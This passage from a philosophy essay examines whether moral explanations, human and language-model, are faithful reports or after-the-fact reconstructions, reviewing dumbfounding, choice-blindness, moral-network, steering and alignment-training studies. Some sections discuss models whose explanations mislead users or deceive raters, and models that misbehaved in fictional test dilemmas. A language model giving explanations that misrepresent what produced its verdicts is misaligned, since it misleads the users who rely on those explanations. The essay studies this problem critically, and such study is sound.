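McHugh and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard for crediting people with a reason. In three online studies, participants read the original story, judged it, typed a reason and read counterarguments. They then chose one of three responses: there was nothing wrong with the behaviour, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted participants who chose the last response as dumbfounded.

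Royzman and colleagues had excluded anyone who endorsed either of two principles when asked about them. People endorsed the *harm principle* if they did not believe that the behaviour was harmless, and the *norm principle* if they thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong even without harm. McHugh and colleagues excluded people only if they had also stated the principle in their own words. In the second and third studies, the harm principle counted only if the person also applied it consistently, for instance by judging that boxing and contact sports are wrong.

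| People included in the count | Dumbfounded, study 1 | Dumbfounded, study 2 | Dumbfounded, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Those who endorsed neither principle | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Those who did not both endorse and express a principle | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| The same, but the harm principle counts only if applied consistently | Not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

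The strongest evidence against Royzman's criteria comes from people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour. In the largest study, 66 of the 125 people who held this view endorsed a principle that supposedly gave them a reason to condemn the behaviour. Endorsing a principle when asked is therefore weak evidence that it guides one's judgments. Even with Royzman's criteria, 9 of the 84 remaining people in that study were dumbfounded, so Royzman's estimate of about zero looks too low. Royzman's count fell from four people to one only after interviews that, as McHugh and colleagues point out, pressured those people to be consistent.

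The new criteria have problems too. Someone may think that the risk of harm counts against what Julie and Mark did, but that it is outweighed or does not count at all when two boxers accept it. Holists about reasons would expect such differences. Using a question about boxing to test whether people apply the harm principle consistently treats the principle as a rule without exceptions, so it is unsurprising that only one of the 111 people in the second study endorsed it, stated it and applied it every time. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may have more specific principles about harm. Requiring people to put a reason in their own words is also questionable, because the two sides disagree partly about whether reasons can influence people who cannot state them.

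Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but uncommon, even with a story researchers designed to produce it. In all three studies, more people said they could give a reason than chose either of the other responses. None of the studies could establish whether those reasons had led to the judgment.

### Experiments in which the cause is known

To catch people giving a mistaken reason, an experimenter needs to know what really influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. The study was in effect a cue-mention test for people, with position as the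 hint.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, using theories about behaviour that they share with those around them. An observer who knew only the circumstances would often give the same explanation. On their account, the explanation is correct when the shared theory is correct, even though the person has no special access to the cause. Mayne and colleagues' finding that models explain their own answers only slightly better than other models do would fit a similar account.

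Newell and Shanks, reviewing such research in 2014, objected that position may not have been the immediate cause of the shoppers' choices. Shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. If so, a shopper who said that the chosen pair seemed best would have described the actual basis of the choice, and the question about position would have concerned a less direct cause. The same difficulty arises when a hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument, because the argument may be the immediate cause of the model's answer.

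Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to test how people explain their moral opinions. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. A hidden patch of glue then lifted two of the statements off the page and exposed reversed versions underneath, so the participants' ratings now expressed the opposite view. The researchers then asked them to explain their answers. 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, a failure the researchers call *choice blindness*. Participants often argued coherently for a position they had rejected moments before.

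Later experiments found the same effect with political opinions. Before a Swedish general election, the same research group secretly altered voters' answers to a survey, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. Rieznik and colleagues (2017) reproduced choice blindness in Argentina. Unlike in the Swedish study, the altered answers did not change how people intended to vote, and people were less confident about them even when they had not noticed the alteration.

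Choice blindness is an especially clear case of confabulation, because reasons for the opposite view can hardly have produced the original answer. It shows that people can sincerely defend a moral position without having reached it by the reasons they give, but not how often they do so when nobody has tampered with their answers. People who have just condemned Julie and Mark, unlike those whose answers were altered, are explaining a judgment they really made.

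### Principles that people follow but cannot state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared the principles in people's verdicts with the principles in their explanations. They gave people pairs of cases that differed in one morally relevant respect and asked them to justify any difference in their judgments. The pairs tested three principles:

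- *Action:* harm that someone causes by acting is worse than harm that someone allows by doing nothing.
- *Contact:* harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than harm that does not.
- *Intention:* harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than harm that someone foresees as a side effect.

Two cases involving a runaway train illustrate the last of these. In the first, a bystander diverts the train towards a heavy man because his body will stop it. In the second, the bystander diverts it towards a heavy object that will stop it, knowing that a man is standing in front of the object. The man dies in both cases, but the plan depends on hitting him only in the first.

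People's judgments followed all three principles, but their explanations generally appealed to action and contact and not to intention. The same method found some explanations that matched the judgments and others that left out what the judgments depended on. Someone who condemns the first bystander more strongly and cannot say why looks dumbfounded, but the verdict fits a principle that philosophers have discussed for centuries.

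This is the best evidence in these studies that a judgment can be both intuitive and principled. But verdicts that fit a principle do not establish that the principle itself is somewhere in the mind, because a collection of narrower habits might produce the same pattern. The studies also do not explain how a principle could produce judgments without coming to mind.

### Principles that work without being consulted

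The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons hold that a person who judges intuitively and states a moral principle afterwards may be describing something that really helped cause the judgment. They first called this account *morphological rationalism*, because it locates the information in a moral principle in the standing structure, or morphology, of a person's mind. A mind can store a rule as a sentence and look it up, or it can be structured to work in accordance with the rule without looking it up. On their view, moral principles usually operate in the second way and help to cause judgments automatically.

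In *Illuminating Reasons*, a book proposal, Horgan and Timmons compare making a moral judgment intuitively to getting a joke. To find a joke funny, a listener must appreciate a lot of background information at once, including how its parts connect. Hardly any of this information comes to mind explicitly, but the listener isn't puzzled about why they laughed and can immediately answer questions about what made the joke work. Horgan and Timmons compare the background information to a lamp that is out of view but colours everything in a scene. They now call their view *chromatic rationalism* after this image.

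Their moral example is a professor called Nicholas, who must finish an overdue article by the next day. As he leaves his office for the library, he sees Tom, a struggling student, coming up the stairs. Tom hasn't noticed him. Nicholas hesitates for an instant, then unlocks his office and resigns himself to an afternoon of helping Tom prepare for the next day's exam. He knows he has no obligation to stay but thinks it is the best thing to do.

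Nicholas also knows that Tom needs at least a C to graduate and has a job waiting that requires a degree. He knows that Tom has missed several appointments but is decent and not manipulative, and that the editors could manage with the article a day or two late. He didn't go through these facts on the landing, but if asked, he could cite any of them immediately and would regard them as relevant. He could also offer a principle, roughly that, all else equal, it is better to help when something as important as a student's future is at stake than to meet a much less important commitment. He would say that the principle explains his decision, but not that he consciously applied it.

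The same explanation could instead be a confabulation. In that case, a pang of sympathy sent Nicholas back to his office, and would have done so even if Tom had been a manipulator with nothing at stake. Nicholas cited graduation and the job only later, because they sounded like respectable reasons. Both versions involve the same quick decision and the same reconstruction afterwards, but the explanation is false about what moved him only in the confabulated version.

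Horgan and Timmons do not think that emotion counts against their reading, because Nicholas's sympathy may itself be a response to what he knows about Tom, just as indignation can be a response to an injustice. Their principles are *defeasible*, and the exceptions are too varied for anyone to refine the principles into exceptionless rules. This makes them qualified generalists, although the judge they describe is hard to distinguish from the one particularists admire.

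Horgan and Timmons's main evidence is how judging feels. They say that the reasons people give seem to fit the judgment they made, and that people normally feel no jolt when asked for their reasons. One might expect a jolt if moral explanations were usually confabulated, because the reasons given would have played no part in the judgment. Horgan and Timmons accept Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people confabulate about their past actions, but think people are normally good at describing their current experience.

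This evidence is weak, because a person can describe an experience accurately and still be wrong about what caused it. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments often defended reversed answers without apparent discomfort, so a lack of discomfort doesn't guarantee that the stated reason produced the judgment. The lower confidence that Rieznik and colleagues found may be a faint sign of error, but people did not recognise it as one.

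Experiments on what changes people's judgments provide better evidence that principles influence them. Cushman, Young and Hauser's findings on intention fit the claim that principles can operate unnoticed, and suggest that people can't always state such a principle later. Stanley and colleagues cite research in which people's agreement with a moral principle predicted their judgments across a range of dilemmas, and in which reminding people of a principle they accepted led many of them to change a judgment. These findings count against treating every quick judgment as a reaction unresponsive to reasons, though they don't show that principles produce most moral judgments.

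### Doubts about one's own motives

The philosopher Christian Miller finds Horgan and Timmons's account more plausible than Haidt's, but he sees a difficulty that may be serious. Like principles, less admirable dispositions such as a fear of embarrassment could influence a judgment without coming to mind. This possibility could support scepticism about whether people understand their own motivating reasons.

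Miller discusses experiments on whether people help in an emergency. A review of 48 such studies found that 75% of people helped when they were alone, compared with less than 53% when they were with others who were secretly working for the experimenter. In studies where everyone present was a real participant, 50% of people helped when alone and 22% helped when in groups. Nisbett and Wilson had cited this line of research as evidence for their own view, because participants tended to deny that other people's presence had affected them. A bystander who says "it didn't look serious" may be right. But fear of looking foolish could also lead someone to say this, and the bystander may be unable to tell the difference.

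Other research suggests that people sometimes choose a principle to suit the verdict. Stanley and colleagues describe a study by Uhlmann and colleagues on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People appealed to whichever moral principle supported their judgment, in a way that matched their political leanings. If someone adopts a principle in one case and drops it in the next, it is unlikely to have guided both judgments. However, both Stanley and Royzman point out that people who reason in a biased way can still have reasons for their judgments.

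Horgan and Timmons may still be right about how moral judgment usually works, despite Miller's difficulty. People could give the right reasons in most cases without anyone knowing which cases were the exceptions. But the difficulty makes their view much less reassuring, because a true reconstruction and a confabulation can feel the same to the person giving them. Motives may also be mixed. Someone who helps a stranger partly to stay in a good mood, but says only that the stranger needed help, has given a true reason and left out another.

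It is also unclear why people can state a principle that they didn't consult when making a judgment. Miller mentions a possible explanation from the philosopher Hanno Sauer, that they once had to learn the principle and practise it until it became a habit. In *Educated Intuitions* (2012), Sauer argues that moral judgments can be both automatic and based on reason, because reasoning mainly affects them over the long run, by forming and maintaining the intuitions from which people later judge.

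A new doctor may have to remind herself to ask for consent before examining a patient, and may think through why it matters. Ten years later, she stops a student who is about to examine a patient without asking, before she has thought of a reason. If she then says that patients have a right to decide, she is putting that reason together afterwards, but it is still a reason she came to react this way. Haidt's model can describe her quick reaction and later explanation, but it focuses on the moment of judgment and so gives little weight to the years of reasoning before it.

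Sauer's view gives people some grounds to trust an explanation when they know how they acquired the intuition. It gives them much less when nobody taught them the principle in words, which may be true of the distinction between means and side effects for most people. Even the doctor's history does not prove that her explanation is correct, because she may have stopped the student out of irritation and cited consent out of habit.

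### How often the reconstruction is wrong

The error rates in these studies depend on the task, and none is an overall rate for moral explanations. Nearly all the shoppers were wrong about whether position had influenced them, but the experimenters had chosen an influence that few people would think of. Most participants missed at least one reversed moral opinion, but the experimenters had reversed it with a trick that people don't encounter in ordinary life. In Cushman, Young and Hauser's study, the same people explained their judgments well for two principles and poorly for a third. The dumbfounding studies concern people who run out of reasons, which is a different failure from giving false ones.

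People seem to often reconstruct their moral reasons, which partly supports the challenge's claim about good judges. But this evidence doesn't depend on the challenge's premise about principles. People who judge quickly may still be following a principle, and it may be a short one even if they can't state it.

Suppose the sister says at once that she must tell her father, and mentions his savings only when her friend asks why. She may have sensed the danger to his savings without putting it into words. Years of reasoning about honesty and money may have trained her to react that way. Or she may have been angry with her brother and thought of the savings only afterwards. Her friend could learn more by asking what she would have done if there had been no loan, though the sister might be wrong about that too.

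## Whether language models judge moral cases holistically

If the sister sensed the danger to her father's savings before she could put it into words, her explanation was true even though she reconstructed it afterwards. The same defence applies to a language model only if the model responds to moral cases in a similar way. Particularists have described how a person could judge well without principles, and Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn to do so. Language models are also neural networks, though much larger than any that existed then.

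### Perception and skill

McDowell describes a kind person's grasp of what a situation requires as "a sort of perceptual capacity". A kind person has to notice more than other people's feelings. Sometimes the important fact is that someone has a right, even though respecting it will upset somebody else, and a person who couldn't recognize such cases would often act wrongly out of gentleness. McDowell therefore doubts that kindness and fairness are separate abilities, and thinks both words refer to aspects of a single sensitivity to what situations require.

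This sensitivity does not work by weighing reasons. When a courageous person sees that she must stay and help, the need for help *silences* the danger, which then gives her no reason to leave. Someone who first has to overcome the wish to run shows self-control, which McDowell, following Aristotle, distinguishes from virtue. A concept-effect test would suit McDowell's judge well, because removing the danger would not change her verdict, and an explanation that never mentioned it would still be complete.

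According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, generalists reply that people also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. The comparison with perception may describe how people reach a verdict without showing what determines it. The comparison also has to cover cases nobody has perceived. The sister wants to know whether telling her father would be right before she does it, and she can have views about imaginary families. A language model giving moral advice is always in this position, since it has only the user's description.

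Other particularists compare moral judgment to a skill. Rousse and Dreyfus, in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, describe how beginners deliberately follow general rules about features they can recognise without yet having the skill, while proficient and expert performers have an intuitive familiarity with the domain. In ethics, principles would then be aids that people rely on while they learn. Language models learn in a different order. Developers first train them on a vast amount of text, which includes many moral rules and particular judgments, and only later on written instructions for how the models should behave.

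Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an experienced judge may have learned a range of differences that a feature such as cruelty can make, with no common core. Dancy compares this to knowing the word "and". The word joins two claims in some sentences, but not in "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" or "the smoke rose higher and higher". Speakers understand all these uses without treating any of them as departures from a central case. Language models handle them too, although nobody programmed them with a definition of "and". This makes Dancy's suggestion about neural networks more plausible than it was in 1999, but it doesn't show what the networks have learned.

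### A small network that learned to sort moral cases

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building such networks. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), he found that a network might be able to classify cases without moral principles, but that revising its classifications was harder. A later network, which he described in 2013, shows more clearly what such a system can learn.

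The cases involve two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case adds a motive or a consequence, such as revenge, self-defence or the suffering of many innocents. The network processes a case one phrase at a time and keeps a running summary in 24 internal units. It then produces a single number, which training pushes towards 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

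Some of the cases resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about abortion, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Many people think you may disconnect yourself, which looks like allowing him to die, but some think that killing to escape such a burden would be wrong. Guarini trained the network to give these two verdicts, then tested the features separately.

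| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Jill allows Jack to die and gains freedom from an imposed burden | Permissible |
| Jill kills Jack and gains freedom from an imposed burden | Impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack | Impermissible |
| Jill (meaningless input) Jack and gains freedom from an imposed burden | Permissible |

The last two cases were unlike anything in the training set. They suggest that killing counts against an act, that freedom from a burden counts in its favour, and that killing outweighs freedom from a burden when both are present.

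The network's internal units support this reading. Each case produces 24 numbers, which Guarini treated as coordinates in a 24-dimensional space. The network was not given information about which cases were alike, but learning the verdicts led it to place similar cases close together. The direction in which the cases varied most ran from permissible acts to impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and relief from extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

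The network classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but the case lay closer to the permissible cases on a distance measure that accounts for each cluster's shape. Guarini's explanation is that freedom outweighs killing in the internal units, and that the final step from these units to the verdict changes the weights but not the directions.

Guarini concludes that *contributory standards* describe the network well. He favours a weak form of these standards, which specifies only which way a feature counts and lets the amount vary. He also wants standards to be *surveyable*, meaning short enough for someone to use as premises in practical reasoning. His results are evidence against the idea that "killing to escape a burden" contributes only as an indivisible whole. If it did, it would be hard to explain why each part moved other cases in a consistent direction.

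Dancy's view is less extreme. He accepts default reasons, which other features can cancel or reverse. Guarini argues against this view by comparing how similar three versions of a case are. A large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. The others must kill him in the first version, wound him badly in the second, and only ask him to make an effort in the third. The killing is morally much more like the wounding than the request, which would be puzzling if the need to save lives had disabled the reason against killing. The argument is persuasive about the cave, but a particularist can agree that the reason against killing keeps its force there and look for a disabler in other cases.

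The network also provides limited evidence about morality, because Guarini chose the verdicts it learned. If short standards fit those verdicts, they will probably fit a network that has learned them. He did not train it on, say, a set of cases in which a promise counts for an act half the time and against it the other half. He also had not analysed the network enough to tell whether some features strengthened or weakened others.

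Guarini's method of testing features separately raises a further problem. Dancy objects that it makes no sense to ask how a promise would count if nothing else were relevant, because the conditions that let it count are themselves relevant. Guarini would remove the other reasons and leave these conditions, the enablers, in place. He admits that this works only if reasons do not also enable one another. Testing a language model this way would require a list of which features act as reasons and which as enablers, and nobody has one.

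### The argument from learning

The training set for Guarini's network included only four cases of killing to escape a burden, but the network classified all 33 new ones as impermissible. It could not have done this by storing each verdict separately. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) make a similar point about people, starting from the way descriptive information changes moral judgments. Someone may think an act wrong on hearing that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result.

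In rough outline, the argument starts from the fact that people learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the moral were *shapeless*, as it is usually put, right acts would have nothing in common that anyone could describe without moral vocabulary, and the examples would give a learner no guidance about the next case. The conclusion is that, since people do learn these words, right acts must share some pattern, and particularists who accept shapelessness are mistaken.

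In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) accepts the challenge of explaining how people acquire moral concepts. He denies that learning from instances requires similarities that only a generalist can recognise. Tsu (2012) gives a limited defence of shapelessness in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. McKeever and Ridge, by contrast, argue that a wise person can be reliable in new situations only if there is a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters that behave in regular ways. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey respond that this exaggerates the range of practical wisdom, since even a wide-ranging skill can fail in a situation unlike any its owner has met.

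Language models strengthen the argument from learning in one respect. They learn moral words from a finite body of text and apply them to new cases, often as people would, so there must be some learnable pattern in how people use those words. But the pattern may be in what people say about acts, including their mistakes, rather than in which acts are right. It may also be far too complicated to state. Its existence therefore does not establish the moral principles that generalists defend.

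### Whether the weights are a principle

A trained model's weights are fixed numbers. Together with a comparatively short program, they determine the probability of every possible answer to every question the model can take in. They therefore form a finite set of rules that covers all the model's verdicts, so the verdicts are not uncodifiable in the strictest sense, which requires that no such set exist. This doesn't make the verdicts correct or settle whether a finite set of rules could cover morality.

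Even if every language model follows a very long principle, that principle is not stateable, partly because of its length. For a model with 70 billion weights, it would fill 70 million pages at a thousand numbers a page, and nobody could understand it or use it to decide whether to tell a father about a loan.

Philosophers have already argued about a similar object, an imagined list of all possible situations, each described in full natural detail and paired with the correct verdict. Nearly everyone agrees that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, so the list would be true and have no exceptions. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that all sides refuse to count it as a principle, because it contains masses of irrelevant detail, strings together endless alternatives and explains nothing. If it did count, generalists would win the argument on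 a technicality, with something that had none of the virtues they claim for principles.

A model's weights are more compact than such a list, since the model can handle cases it has never seen, but they have the same main defect. The weights that produce a verdict about a promise are also used for spelling and French grammar, and they make the verdict depend partly on wording that has no moral importance. They could help explain why the model gave its answer, but not why the answer was right.

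Moral explanations depend on whether a short description can capture the weights well enough. Guarini distinguishes the direction in which a consideration counts from the amount it counts. Suppose that the conditions under which a promise counts in favour of silence fit into a sentence or two, but that its strength varies in ways nobody could write down. Those conditions would still provide a usable standard, and a model could truthfully report that the promise counted in favour of silence. If the conditions themselves were too numerous to survey, there would be no short standard. The model could then truthfully say that the promise counted in this case, but it could not say when a promise would count.

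As with people's intuitive judgments, a standard could fit many of a model's verdicts without having produced them. McDowell borrows an example from Wittgenstein in which someone who seems to be adding 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004 and 1008. The earlier numbers fit "add 2", but they also fit whatever the person was really doing. McDowell uses this to attack the idea that understanding a rule is an inner mechanism that reliably produces correct answers. A language model does contain a mechanism, and researchers can inspect it, but a thousand verdicts that fit a principle don't establish what the model will do in the next case.

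### What moves a model's verdicts

Researchers can at least find out how verdicts change with circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then altered the dilemmas in three ways where this was feasible:

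- A *consequentialist* change spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for instance that it prevents greater loss of life.
- An *emotional* change describes the victims' suffering vividly, for instance their terrified screams.
- A *relational* change replaces strangers with people close to the person deciding, so that the hostages become "your family".

Each model answered every version 60 times, with varied wording and order of options. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule. The changes made nearly all of them more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequentialist changes had the largest average effect. The models answered without written reasoning where it could be switched off, and a separate check with reasoning switched on found only marginal differences. So these shifts did not depend on a chain of thought that discussed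 the change.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the order was different. People shifted by 12.2 points for relational changes, 10.5 for emotional ones and 8.3 for consequentialist ones. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes, an older open model, on only 35%, but OpenHermes's responses to emotional changes correlated more strongly with people's (0.61 against 0.50). With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from zero, and most of the published correlations are lower than that.

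These results show that the models' verdicts depend on the circumstances, which is context sensitivity in a broad sense. They do not show that the effect of one feature depends on another, as it did in the example about watering plants, let alone that the models' reasons are holistic. Even an atomist would become more willing to kill the gang leader if the hostages were family, because loyalty would be one more reason for doing so.

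Sauter and Schirmer changed one thing at a time and acknowledge that this rules out studying interactions. Their material would still be a good starting point for studying them, because 108 of the dilemmas have all three kinds of change. Combining the changes in every possible way would give eight versions of each of these dilemmas, and the study already has four of the eight.

Such an experiment would need to report more than averages, which can hide the pattern that would most interest a holist. If a family tie made a model 20 points more willing to break a rule in half the cases and 20 points less willing in the other half, the average shift would be zero. The published averages may reflect a simpler pattern in which each change adds a roughly constant amount. Across the 22 models, those that started out strict and those that started out lenient shifted by about the same amount. But this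 compares whole models, and it could hide a great deal of variation between dilemmas.

The changes also differ in how much new information they add. Making the hostages family members adds a fact that many people consider relevant, whereas describing terrified screams may only make the known facts more vivid. Someone who had already taken the hostages' suffering into account might have no reason to change their mind because of the screams. The study has no control condition with morally irrelevant changes, so part of the shift could be a reaction to added text of any kind.

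### Moral directions inside the model

Sauter and Schirmer also looked for the source of these shifts in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a model reads a text, it computes lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers subtracted the activations for each original dilemma from those for its altered version and averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. They then added the resulting direction to the model's activations on 32 new dilemmas, or subtracted it. Adding it made the shifts larger, while subtracting it shrank and eventually reversed them, and the model lost only 1 to 3 percentage points on tests of other abilities.

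A single direction that works across many dilemmas looks more like one of Guarini's contributory standards than like a fresh response to each case. But the weighting selected for whatever made the model choose the rule-breaking option, so the direction may partly represent a general willingness to break rules. The reversal fits this explanation, because a model that had only stopped responding to the change would have returned to its original verdict without going past it.

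Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for more specific moral concepts in 14 models. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They computed a direction for each foundation by subtracting a model's average activations on other scenarios from its average on short scenarios about that foundation. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and the directions separated the posts in line with the labels. This structure was present before the models were trained as assistants, and that training changed only parts of it. Pushing activations along a direction changed the models' moral answers in predictable ways.

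So these models do have internal representations of general moral concerns, which can affect their verdicts. An explanation that cited loyalty would at least refer to something the model can represent. But a particularist can accept this, because a holist needs general concepts as much as a generalist does, and loyalty can be recognised in every case while counting differently from case to case. The sister's loyalty to her brother favours silence, and her loyalty to her father favours telling him. The dispute is about whether a concern such as loyalty counts the same way in every case, and finding a direction for loyalty in the model doesn't settle that.

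On present evidence, language models' verdicts depend on circumstances and draw on general moral concepts, but nobody has shown that their reasons behave holistically. Even so, the models may not follow principles that can be stated. If every feature always counted in the same direction, how much it counted could still depend on so many other things that no short rule would predict the verdict. The challenge to faithfulness tests requires only this weaker possibility and a separate ability of the model to identify the features that mattered in its explanation of the verdict.

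Guarini sketches a machine in which standards remain implicit in one part while another part extracts them and puts them into words. The extraction could go wrong, and the system might then detect a mismatch between its quick classifications and the standards it states. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he treats short standards as attempts to articulate how cases resemble one another. An explanation of this kind would be an attempt to reconstruct real resemblances. His own network had no part that extracted standards. A language model can put standards into words, but it may have learned those words from people's explanations rather than from its own processing.

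### Training on rules and training on reasons

Developers influence both how a model judges and what it says about its judgments. In *deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024, a model received a request together with the relevant written safety policy and wrote a chain of thought that applied the policy before answering. A second model graded the results. The researchers then trained the model on the best examples with the policy removed from the request, so that it learned to recall the rules itself. In a further stage, they rewarded answers that complied with the policy, using a grader that did not see the chain of thought.

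This comes close to the generalist picture of a judge who remembers a rule, checks whether it applies and draws a conclusion. A chain of thought that quotes the rule may well produce the answer. But the first stage also trains the model to quote rules, so it could quote them even when something else determined the answer. The quotation shows that the model has learned the rule. Corrupting or removing the quotation would help show whether the answer depended on it.

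Anthropic's constitution favours judgment over strict rules, partly because of a worry about how training generalises. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this is not in the person's interest. They fear that the model might learn more generally that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. In that case a broad and harmful disposition would lie behind its later verdicts, even though the written rule was narrow and harmless.

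Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence on this question in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models on different kinds of material and checked whether good behaviour carried over to unfamiliar situations. Training on cases that resembled a test improved scores on that test but not behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked much better and nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

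These models therefore learned more from material about why to act in certain ways than from cases alone, which taught them less than a particularist might have hoped. This resembles Sauer's account of educated intuitions, in which years of reasoning train the quick judgments people make later. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons, since advice and stories presumably differ from test-like cases in other ways, such as variety. Still, it suggests that explanations can shape a model's judgment even if the model does not use them when it answers.

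They can also shape what the model writes. A model trained on many good arguments for honesty may become more honest, and it will almost certainly get better at giving those arguments. If it later advises the sister to speak to her father because he has a right to know, the training may have made it sensitive to his rights or only taught it to mention them. A concept-effect test that varied whether he had such a right could help distinguish the two.

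## When a reconstructed explanation misleads

A model that has only learned to mention the father's right to know may still give the sister a good argument. Whatever produced the model's answer, the father does have some claim to know, before he signs, that his son has no salary. But if she thinks the argument explains why the model told her to speak, she will be wrong about the model. A moral explanation can *report* what led the judge to the verdict or *justify* the verdict, and people often use a single sentence for both.

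### Reports and justifications

"You should tell him, because he has a right to know" can be read as a justification of the model's advice or as a report of why the model gave it. It is a good justification if the father has this right and the right supports telling him, and a true report if the right made a difference to the answer. If the model simply sides with whoever is asking, the sentence can still be a good justification, but it is a false report. A true report would be "I told you to speak because you seemed to want to," which doesn't justify the advice.

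The sister may need only the justification. She knows her father and the loan, so she can check the argument herself. But she may trust the verdict because she assumes the model sensibly weighed her promise against her father's rights. In that case she needs a true report of how the model reached it, because the verdict is evidence about the balance of those reasons only if they influenced it.

Particularists can't separate justification from report as cleanly as generalists can. If justifying a verdict means bringing it under a true principle, someone who had no part in the verdict can do it. On Dancy's account, which Tuck (2025) discusses in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*, people justify a choice by telling the story of the situation as they see it, so that others come to see it the same way. The justification is then partly a report of the judge's own view. But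 Dancy adds that it succeeds when the story "sounds right", which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg called plausibility. A story can sound right even if the teller never saw the situation that way.

### Deception with and without intention

Deceiving people usually means intentionally making them believe something you think is false. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) defines sincerity similarly. Speakers are sincere if they intend to say what they say and believe it, insincere if they intend to say it but don't believe it, and neither if they didn't intend to say it. Schwartzman's example of the last case is someone who admires Justice X and despises Justice Y, but mixes up their names in a heated argument and declares that X is always wrong. He adds that sincerity probably depends on what people think they believe, so they can be sincere but wrong about what they actually believe.

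Philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions or beliefs. If models have neither, their explanations cannot be sincere or insincere, so we could not call them honest or call them lies. "Confabulation" is also a loose word for what models do, since people who confabulate are sincere.

Deception can occur without intention. A hoverfly's stripes have spread because birds mistake the fly for a wasp and avoid it. A model's explanations would be deceptive in a similar sense if training had favoured them because people wrongly believed them. This could happen if the people who rate a model's answers prefer respectable moral reasons and assume that these reasons produced the answers. To show that it has happened, researchers would need to know why the raters preferred the answers they did.

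On a weaker notion, an explanation is *misleading* if a reasonable reader who takes it in the usual way will form a false belief about what led to the verdict. This notion fits language models best because researchers can test for it without settling what the model intends. Someone can still be responsible for an explanation that misleads in this sense. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, argues that judges must not deliberately mislead their readers, and that failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a misreading they foresee is almost as culpable. A company may be similarly culpable if it knows that users mistake a chain of thought for a record of the decision and does nothing about it.

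### Conditions for an honest reconstruction

A reconstruction comes after the judgment, but it need not mislead anyone. Four conditions seem reasonable:

1. The features it cites really affected the verdict.
2. It does not deny any influence that was present.
3. It changes when evidence against it appears.
4. The judge does not offer it as a record of the process.

Requiring cited features to affect the verdict can exclude reasons that mattered when a judge has more reasons than necessary. Schwartzman imagines an appeal judge who believes that either of two legal reasons is enough for the same outcome. Removing one of them would not change his vote, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. We should therefore also count a feature if removing it would have changed the verdict in the absence of the other sufficient reasons.

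This amendment accepts some reasons that came too late to influence the decision. Pat had already declined a swim because it was too much effort, but he would also have declined because of the crowd. The timing shows that the crowd was not his reason. But a language model usually has all the facts from the start, and its answers alone may not show which of two sufficient reasons produced them.

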